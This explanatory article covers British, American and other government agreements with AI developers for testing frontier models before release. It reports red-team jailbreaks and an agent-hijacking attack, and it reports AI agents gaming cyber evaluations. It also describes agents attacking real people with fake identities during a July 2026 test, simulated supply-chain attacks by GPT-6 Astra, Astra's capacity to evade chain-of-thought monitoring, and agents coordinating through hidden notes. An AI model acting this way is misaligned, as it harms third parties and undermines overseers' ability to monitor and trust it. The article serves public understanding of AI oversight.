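# Bilateral agreements as a route to AI oversight without legislation

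## What counts as a bilateral AI agreement

A bilateral AI agreement is an arrangement between a government body and an AI developer, or between two governments, to examine advanced AI systems and share the findings. Most are memorandums of understanding (MOUs), signed documents that record what the parties intend to do and are usually worded so that no court can enforce them. In Britain and the United States, these agreements let officials examine powerful new AI systems before the public has them, a role that legislation plays in many other industries. People disagree about whether the agreements do this well enough to substitute for a law.

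These agreements cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. A few developers train them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Frontier models can write software, explain laboratory methods and search code for security holes, but even their developers can only learn how well they do these things by testing them. Testing by outsiders before release is called pre-deployment evaluation. The developer gives the testers access to the model, often with its safeguards weakened or switched off, and they try to find out what a determined user could get from it.

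The testers work for institutes, public bodies that governments set up for the purpose. Britain founded its own in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* reported the change alongside a new memorandum with Anthropic. The US Commerce Department created the American institute after a 2023 executive order as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it signed its May 2026 agreements under that name. By 12 October 2026 Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation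 and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind.

Neither institute is a regulator or can order a developer to hand over a model or hold one back. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

One reason to review AI models before release is to prevent misuse. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, described the American aim as catching threats, from help with cyberattacks to military misuse, before a system reaches the general public. Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm well outside the United States because it could find unknown software vulnerabilities and build working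 attacks on them without human help. An institute that sees such a model early can warn the people who maintain the vulnerable software before attackers have access to the model.

Governments also want to know where they stand against rivals. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced the May 2026 agreements, lists voluntary product improvements by developers and an understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the agreements' purposes. Developers have their own reasons to take part. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton told Fox Business, in *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, that rigorous testing is essential to building trust in advanced systems and helps the company stay ahead of criminal misuse.

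All this could also happen under a statute, as it does with cars. ABC News compared AI testing to the work of the US highway safety agency, which crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. The agency doesn't need manufacturers' goodwill to get cars, because it can buy them. An unreleased AI model sits on its developer's own servers, so an institute without legal powers has to ask for access. This problem mostly disappears once a model is released. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download, as Axios noted in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Agreements matter most in the weeks or months before release, when only the developer can grant access.

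### Five instruments

A government can use at least five kinds of instrument to get something it wants from an AI developer. People often call any of them a deal or a commitment, but they differ greatly in whom they bind and who can act on a breach.

The bilateral MOU is the loosest instrument that still has two sides. One example is the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the British ministry that UK AISI belongs to. Its general terms describe it as "voluntary, not legally binding", although it looks like a contract, with both parties' postal addresses, a 36-month term and the names of a Secretary of State and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The commitments are also worded tentatively. Google DeepMind "may offer" engineering help and "will seek to"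 build a version of its Gemini model around England's national curriculum. If either side did nothing for the full term, the other could do little more than complain. The Australian Government (2026) was blunter, describing its memorandum with Anthropic as "not intended to have legal effect".

A pledge is unilateral because one or more companies promise something in public and nobody owes them anything in return. The standard AI example is the set of voluntary commitments that leading developers made to the Biden White House in 2023. Breaking a pledge embarrasses the companies that made it, but no one has standing to enforce it, except where consumer-protection law on misleading the public applies.

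A contract binds both parties, and either can sue if the other breaches it. Governments mostly sign contracts with AI companies as customers. DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the British government's website, starting with help for jobseekers. Projects of that kind ordinarily run under contract. Anthropic describes this one as building on its February 2025 memorandum with the British government, but that document, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), is non-binding and leaves later procurement decisions open. A ministry and a company can therefore have both kinds of agreement at once. Here, a contract would cover the jobseekers' assistant, while the memorandum covers work on the security risks of frontier models.

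An executive order is an instruction from the US president to the executive branch. It binds federal agencies, and the president enforces it by managing them. It cannot create duties for a company unless a statute already gives the president power over that company's conduct. For example, Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, directs agencies to set up a review procedure but only invites developers to take part. Developers may offer the government their "covered frontier models", which are those above a classified threshold of cyber capability, for up to 30 days before passing them to trusted partners.

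A statute binds developers whether or not they agree to it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts duties on developers that supply general-purpose models in the EU and gives the European Commission the power to fine them. Legislation is the benchmark for the other four.

Two American arrangements from 2026 are not bilateral in form, but they belong in this discussion because they rest on the developer's consent, as an MOU does. The voluntary framework, the review procedure that followed the June order, is open to every developer with a qualifying model. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, is a single text signed by President Trump and six companies, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) list in *AISN #83* as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. In substance it is closer to a pledge, since the companies make the promises. Meta's position in June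 2026 illustrates the reliance on consent. According to New York Times reporting that Stanciuc summarised, Meta was then the only major US developer that had not agreed to federal review of its models, and the administration responded by sending emails pressing it to join.

### Two families

In the first type of bilateral agreement, a developer agrees to give an institute or its parent ministry access to its models. The first American memoranda, from August 2024, set up a framework for the US institute to receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their public release. The institute in turn planned to suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

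Not every memorandum between a government and a developer is about oversight, and the titles don't reliably show which ones are. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), one section of four covers security. The rest cover economic promise, adoption in government and business, and infrastructure. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic includes plans for technical exchanges with the country's AI Safety Institute but does not mention access to unreleased models, and it has more text on energy, data centres, start-ups and skills. Both documents are partly industrial policy, so counting all such memoranda as oversight would make the network of oversight agreements look denser than it is.

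Testing sometimes begins before a memorandum is published. Google DeepMind has worked with UK AISI on tests of its most capable models since the institute's first month, two years before the memoranda of December 2025, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025).

The second kind of agreement is between two governments. Governments do not own the leading models, so they exchange methods, staff and findings instead. When Britain and the United States signed a memorandum in April 2024, their AI safety institutes planned a common approach to testing, staff exchanges and at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. These agreements are no more binding than the first kind. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding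 Between the Government of the United States of America*, the text of the two countries' Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025, disclaims any legal obligation. It gives the partnership between the institutes one bullet point amid long passages on nuclear power and quantum computing.

The families of agreements depend on each other. In 2024, the US institute planned to work with its British partner when giving feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI. This dependence can also do harm. In October 2026, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed a request that American developers not share new models with UK AISI before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). While the request stood, the US government was asking developers not to carry out their agreements with Britain, to which it was not a party.

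### Chronology

- November 2023: Britain founds the AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI.
- April 2024: Britain and the United States sign a memorandum on testing advanced models.
- 29 August 2024: the US AI Safety Institute announces its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI.
- 13 February 2025: Britain signs a memorandum with Anthropic. In the same month its institute swaps "Safety" for "Security" in its name.
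- June 2025: the US institute becomes CAISI.
- 21 July 2025: Britain publishes its memorandum with OpenAI.
- 18 September 2025: Britain and the United States sign the Technology Prosperity Deal.
- 11 December 2025: Britain publishes its memorandum with Google DeepMind. On the same day UK AISI launches a separate research memorandum with the company, covering shared data and joint publications, which the UK AI Security Institute announced in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.
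- 1 April 2026: Australia signs its memorandum with Anthropic.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated memoranda.
- 25 May 2026: Australia publishes an outline of a memorandum with Britain. It links UK AISI with an Australian institute that was still being set up, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).
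- 12 June 2026: Singapore and Microsoft sign a memorandum on AI safety and security.
- 23 October 2026: OpenAI announces an agreement with NASK, a Polish national research institute, on ways to assess advanced systems. It gave no budget, timetable or testing methods, according to EconoTimes, in *Poland’s NASK and OpenAI Sign Pact to Explore AI Safety Research*.

Seven of these agreements date from April to October 2026, compared with eight from April 2024 to December 2025. The newer ones also involve more countries. But agreements are easy to sign, so their number is a poor measure of how much testing takes place. CAISI's count of completed evaluations is more informative. It had passed 40 by May 2026, including some evaluations of models that had not yet been released.

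### Four tests

Four properties decide how far an arrangement of this kind can do the work of a law.

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is designed to be almost unenforceable. If one party breaks its promise, the other party, a court or a regulator has almost no power to make it comply or to penalize it.

Durability is how well an arrangement can survive a change of government, company leadership or political mood. It depends only partly on the expiry date. Google DeepMind's memorandum with Britain runs for 36 months from its signing, but it isn't binding, so either side could lose interest much sooner.

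Transparency is the degree to which outsiders can read an arrangement's terms and the results it produces. The British memoranda are not enforceable, but anyone can read them in full online. A government's own procedures can also lack transparency. The White House finalised its voluntary framework in August 2026 but had not released it as of 10 September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

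Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain to a legislature, a court or the public what an arrangement has achieved and where it has failed. A British memorandum provides some accountability because a minister signs it, and ministers answer to Parliament. Under the Accord, the companies have agreed to aim for a compliance review by 31 January 2027, carried out by an independent committee of each company's own board, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post.

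## What developers and institutes agree to, and how a test runs

Britain has published memoranda with three frontier developers. These short documents are mostly about AI in public services, science and the economy. Each contains only a few sentences on the security of frontier models, and none describes how a test works.

| | Anthropic (February 2025) | OpenAI (July 2025) | Google DeepMind (December 2025) |
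|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Better public services, responsible deployment | Economic growth, better public services | The government's AI action plan, preparedness for "transformative AI" |
| Access to models | No clause | No clause | "Priority technical access" for UK AISI |
| Research | Continue existing work with UK AISI | "May include" information sharing and safety research | Joint research on safety, security and resilience |
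| Confidentiality | No clause | No clause | Personal data only |
| Money | Leaves procurement open | Leaves procurement open | No financial commitments |
| Ending | No date | No date | 36 months after the last signature |
| Legal effect | Not legally binding | Not legally binding | Not legally binding |

Only the Google DeepMind memorandum contains a promise of access, and DSIT did not define the terms of that promise. "Priority" could mean ahead of the public, ahead of other testers, or only a quick reply to emails. "Technical access" could mean anything from a customer account with generous limits to a copy of the model with its safeguards removed. The promise also has no deadline, so Google DeepMind could keep it by giving access to a model the day before launch.

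DSIT and Anthropic agreed in their memorandum to continue a research collaboration, through UK AISI, on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The OpenAI memorandum is vaguer. In it, DSIT and OpenAI wrote that their cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. OpenAI described the terms as "non-binding commitments to explore", so a couple of meetings would satisfy them.

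But the wording does not reliably show how closely the two sides work together. When OpenAI and DSIT published the vaguest of the three memoranda, UK AISI was halfway through a test lasting several months, for which OpenAI had given it access to unreleased safeguards and internal policy documents. The memorandum gave political backing to a testing relationship that already existed.

Some clauses cover information that a test would not produce. Google DeepMind agreed to exchange indicators of accelerating AI progress and of economic effects. Anthropic offered data from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use its models across the economy. Google DeepMind's separate research memorandum with UK AISI covers more technical work. Isaac and Larter listed its topics as monitoring the reasoning that models write out, studying models that follow instructions correctly yet act against people's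 wellbeing, and simulating AI's effects on the economy.

The only rule on information in any of the three texts covers personal data. None of them covers trade secrets, who in government may see a test result, or whether UK AISI may publish it. This gap is odd, because developers show UK AISI some of their most sensitive material. Confidentiality rules probably exist elsewhere. Anthropic's description of its 2025 tests refers to its "respective agreements" with the two institutes, and the February 2025 memorandum with DSIT is not detailed enough to govern those tests.

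Under DSIT's money clauses, which deal with fairness between suppliers, Google DeepMind's participation neither helps nor hurts it in later competitions for government work. None of the clauses addresses the risk that DSIT, which includes UK AISI, might be lenient with a company's models because it hopes for engineering help and investment from that company.

On 5 May 2026, the day CAISI announced its new agreements, UK AISI announced a collaboration with a new partner, Microsoft, on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

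### The American agreements and their legal form

NIST has described the American agreements in two press releases, but the texts remain unpublished. In August 2024, NIST called each one a memorandum of understanding. It said the agreements covered access to new models and plans for joint research on how to evaluate and reduce risks.

In its May 2026 release, NIST wrote more about practice and less about form, calling the arrangements simply "agreements". It said it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements now support testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of government can take part.

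Federal law also lets laboratories like NIST's sign a stronger form of agreement, a contract called a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but no money, and the parties agree in advance who will own any inventions. The law forbids the laboratory to disclose its partner's trade secrets and lets it withhold the results of the joint work for up to five years, even from people who request them under the Freedom of Information Act.

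Neither NIST release mentions a CRADA, so the American agreements appear to be MOUs. If so, developers would have to protect their secrets through general law, such as the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential business information, and through any separate non-disclosure agreements. A CRADA would give both sides firmer rights over information and inventions, but it would not by itself let CAISI demand a model or stop a launch.

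### From notice to publication

A test begins when a developer tells an institute that a model is coming. None of the published texts sets a notice period. In October 2024, UK AISI wrote that it had focused its testing on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general-purpose capability, but it can choose only from models it knows about.

The two sides then have to choose which version of the model to test. A model keeps changing until launch, and its safeguards are often finished last. Testing an early version leaves time to fix what the testers find, but a later version is closer to what the public will get. Under the American voluntary framework of August 2026, officials reportedly asked for versions as close to launch-ready as possible (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic gave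 both institutes several early versions of its safeguards and then newer ones as it built them.

The access testers need depends on the kind of test. A capability test measures what a model can do for someone who has got past its defences, so testers want those defences off. They want them on for a safeguard test, which measures how hard the defences are to get past. The institutes use both kinds of test. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a range of configurations, from unprotected models to fully guarded ones. Government testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. Anthropic also gave them design documents, a list of known weaknesses and live scores from the filters to help them decide where to look.

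Classified testing also involves the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. CAISI convenes the taskforce, and its members regularly give feedback on evaluations. They may know things about weapons or foreign intelligence services that a company's own testers do not, but officials may not be able to explain a classified result to the developer in full.

Testers may have a few rushed days or weeks, or several months, and the computing power they can use also varies. These limits affect a test's result as well as its precision. UK AISI found in 2026 that when it raised the usual caps on computing, AI agents solved harder tasks and the measured pace of progress also differed. A test with little time or computing power therefore tends to understate what a model can do.

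During the test, the institute reports problems as it finds them. The developer decides which to fix and how, then sends the institute a new version to attack. The developer also decides whether to release the model. No published agreement gives the institute a vote on the release, or requires the developer to wait until testing is finished.

The last step is publication. Developers usually release a system card, a document that summarises the tests on a new model and may include the institute's findings. The institute may also publish its own account, though this was rare at first. The business magazine Raconteur counted only two detailed evaluations from UK AISI when the institute had tested 22 models. Those two covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which the British and American institutes tested together before release in late 2024.

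### One test from start to finish

The best-documented case is ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025. It operates a computer and browses the web on a user's behalf. The British and American institutes both worked on it, with different aims.

In May, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the model OpenAI released in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company supplied prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. UK AISI could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor for dangerous requests, and OpenAI switched off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts.

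The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. They attacked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and they attacked again, with meetings about once a week. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, change how it enforced its rules, and retrain the filters. By the end, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated techniques, and developing an attack set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they finished.

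CAISI tested whether an outsider could turn the agent against its user. It used early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown flaws. At first CAISI thought the product's other protections made both unusable, but when it combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported this immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

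OpenAI published its account on 12 September 2025. The company was describing its own good conduct, so it matters that both institutes supported the account, at least in outline. NIST wrote that CAISI's work had resulted in "concrete security improvements". The day after OpenAI's post, AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that the work was voluntary and had depended on non-public tools and details of the safeguards. Neither institute gave a list of findings to check against OpenAI's, and OpenAI did not state how many of UK AISI's reports led to no change.

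OpenAI says CAISI attacked a product that was already on sale, so the two flaws had probably reached users before anyone fixed them. Early access alone did not catch them. But the repair took one day, which is less time than most regulators would need to order one. Cooperation was also easy in this case because the flaws endangered OpenAI's own customers and the fix did not delay a launch.

Anthropic's account, from the same day, describes a more extensive change. Before release, both institutes tested its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found several ways to disguise a harmful request so that the filters missed it. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure the safeguards, because patching that single attack would have left the models open to similar ones. Anthropic and the institutes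 were in daily contact at critical moments. The institutes also questioned Anthropic's assumptions about what evidence it needed before calling a model safe, which is closer to a regulator's work than finding bugs is.

### How much testing, and what it has found

UK AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had tested more than 30 frontier systems in two years. One system can go through several evaluations, so comparing this figure with CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations doesn't show which institute does more testing.

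The institutes can do some of this work without an agreement. In July 2026, the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. The same month, UK AISI reported that recent Chinese models with downloadable weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. But the institute still needs access to closed models to make these comparisons.

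Cyber capability is also the area where models have outgrown the tests fastest. UK AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an AI agent tries to break into over many steps. In May 2026, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved one range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

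UK AISI then built a harder range, called Zero Energy. Its network had been through a security design review, and the designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports a test of three OpenAI models on the range. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that both Astra models beat the range the first time it was used. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so an ordinary user would not get the same performance. Still, once a model solves the hardest test available, the institute can't measure how much further its abilities go.

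Agents also cheat, so a score may reflect a shortcut instead of the skill the test was designed to measure. On 21 July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and days later agents in one of its tests went well beyond cheating.

### The July 2026 testing incident

On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a testing system through an anonymity network. The staff running the test checked their agents' activity and found that one had submitted malicious code to a real, public software project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Within about an hour, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

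The test compared an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a software project, the person who approves changes, to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

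The problem occurred in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%. Nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, a rate of about one in five for that model. However, the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so the rate is weak evidence of how often the model would do this elsewhere.

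UK AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had the developers' cyber filters switched off to see the models' full ability. Both were common practice among testers. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents broke the rules in some correctly configured runs too. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone. The monitoring wasn't designed to follow a test as it ran, which helps explain why the activity that began on 25 July lasted up to three days.

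The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. UK AISI conceded part of the point, writing that it had once judged the risk of internet access acceptable and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Another tester disclosed similar incidents the same day, 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). That week Meta became the third large developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to report that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, as Nolan noted.

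OpenAI responded that the configurations with reduced safeguards did not reflect ordinary use, and called for better standards for testing environments. UK AISI promised tighter network controls, real-time monitoring and a requirement that staff justify internet access each time. It published an update on the changes on 1 October and a study of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October. It planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

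None of the published memoranda assigns responsibility if a test harms a third party, or requires the institute to tell anyone. UK AISI chose to notify GitHub and to publish. The incident also changed how OpenAI works with outside testers. While preparing its next model in August, the company announced that it would send them its recommended security controls for higher-risk evaluations.

### GPT-6 Astra: the institute advises and the developer decides

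That next model was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cyber capability under its own rules for managing dangerous abilities, the first of its models to reach that level. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

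Before the release, UK AISI tested whether Astra would behave as the agents had in July. This time the testers used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the whole scenario, so no action could reach a real person. They again switched off the cyber filters to see what the model would attempt when nothing blocked it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, and that it created fake identities. Astra attempted such attacks in almost three of every ten simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026).

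OpenAI, by contrast, reported that in its own tests Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, figures quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

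Both sets of results can be accurate, because the scenarios differ and a model can behave well in one kind but not another. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the card saying that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Without UK AISI, though, the public would have had mainly the reassuring numbers, which is a good argument for outside testing, whatever its legal form.

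UK AISI's other finding concerned how easily developers can monitor a model. They watch for misbehaviour partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This is harder if the model can do difficult tasks without writing out its reasoning, or can control what it writes. UK AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve half of maths problems with a measured length of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. When asked to shape their reasoning in a particular way, Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%.

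Up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were also missing in long simulated cyber tasks, a practical problem because UK AISI intended to use such summaries to monitor its own cyber tests. UK AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether the model does so.

UK AISI also did not have time to finish testing how well people can monitor Astra when the model works as an agent, the setting that caused the trouble in July. It noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis, and that the 30.9-minute estimate might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

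OpenAI released the model anyway. It acknowledged in the system card that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and wrote that it took the trend seriously, but it judged Astra less likely to break safety rules. It also extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to outside customers whose Astra agents use tools. Those may be reasonable judgements, but they were OpenAI's to make, and UK AISI had no power to delay the launch even though its tests were unfinished.

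OpenAI published UK AISI's results in the system card but left the simulated attacks out of its launch announcement, as Socket pointed out. UK AISI published its own report on 28 September, 25 days after the release.

### Where the process breaks

Short testing windows are the most visible weakness, and they affected Apollo Research, a private evaluator, as well as the government testers. Apollo had limited time with Astra, and at the highest reasoning setting the model mentioned in 50.6% of samples that it might be in a test. Apollo told OpenAI that, for both reasons, low rates of misbehaviour in its results were not substantial evidence either way. More time would only partly help, because a longer test of a model that recognises tests may just produce more data of doubtful value.

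Later versions are harder to deal with, because the results of even a well-run test can go out of date. The Mythos Preview version that solved UK AISI's second cyber range in May came only a month after the model's launch, and it outperformed the version the institute had tested first. The products around a model change too. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra system card for "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A safeguard test from August would have tested different software. Developers could send each significant update back to the institute, as Anthropic did with its filters, but the published memoranda do not require it.

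The largest gap is models that a developer uses internally before release, or never releases. A test scheduled around a launch comes too late for these. Nolan reported that OpenAI's researchers traced its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, back to early May 2026, when agents working on security tests of an unreleased model began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository. Over time, they used the repository to share partial attacks and divide up the work.

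OpenAI has since introduced its own alignment check, which a model like Astra must pass before staff can use it, and it monitors all internal use of Astra with tools. UK AISI similarly concluded from its July incident that agents in internal research settings can cause harm, as can people misusing public models.

Under the agreements, institutes can test systems inside companies when developers allow it, as CAISI has done with unreleased models. In July 2026, UK AISI published early lessons from attacking the internal monitoring systems of frontier developers that had given it access.

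## The US voluntary review framework and the White House Accord of 2026

CAISI tests models under agreements with individual developers. In June 2026 President Trump used an executive order to create a separate process, run mainly by security agencies, for getting access to unreleased models. Congress passed no new law to support it, so it depends on developers agreeing to take part.

According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the administration spent its first year dismantling Biden-era AI safety policy. Its attitude changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. An early, unsigned draft of the order would have made government vetting mandatory, according to reports cited by Tom's Hardware. In May, people at leading AI companies told Axios that developers saw a need to cooperate to avoid "more draconian steps".

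Officials disagreed about how far to go. A Politico report, summarised by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described three camps. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, put innovation first. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because foreign adversaries might turn them into weapons. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at their models, and the order largely follows their approach.

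Trump almost signed an earlier version of the order in May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had already invited AI executives to the Oval Office when it cancelled the ceremony, after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and the June order gives it 30. Politico called this the industry's "latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). There was also a practical case for the shorter review, because 90 days is longer than the 69 days between OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June and its release of GPT-6 Astra.

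### What section 3 of the order sets up

Section 3 gave three departments until 1 August to build the procedure: the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department had only a consulting role, through NIST. The text, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention CAISI. A Commerce spokesperson declined to answer Axios's questions about the omission.

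The procedure starts with a classified benchmark covering a model's advanced cyber capabilities. Officials use it to set a threshold, and a model that meets the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. Since the threshold is secret, developers can't determine on their own whether their models meet it, but they can ask the government about a model that is still in development. Officials may share their assessments "as appropriate".

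The benchmark measures only hacking, whereas the institutes also test whether a model can help make a pathogen. A model that gave excellent advice on making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify under it. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) similarly described the whole order as focused on cybersecurity and national security, not on AI safety more broadly.

A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The period ends when those partners get the model, although press accounts often shorten this to 30 days before release. The order does not fix how long the public must wait after that. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave officials a model on Monday and partners the same model on Wednesday would be within the terms. Access is subject to requirements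 on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, far more than the British memoranda contain.

Trusted partners are organisations that receive a model early so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their systems before attackers have the same tool. Under the order, developers "collaborate with the Federal Government" to choose them. Another section states that operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get better defences, including covered models where appropriate. The order has no rule for settling disagreements between a developer and the government over who gets access.

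Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section may be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The May draft contained the same clause. Before that draft, some officials had publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it.

This clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 leaves their other legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, which took them out of public use. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court, as is usual for executive orders, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not rely on the order to challenge the decision.

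*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model" and relies on existing budgets. It also warns that the review would concentrate sensitive details of models and cyber threats in federal systems, which hackers might target.

### Trusted partners in practice

Officials asked OpenAI to limit a release before the framework was in place. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and had told officials who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump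 Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The request therefore delayed a general launch by at least 12 days. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes OpenAI as acting under pressure from the administration, which had vetted the first recipients.

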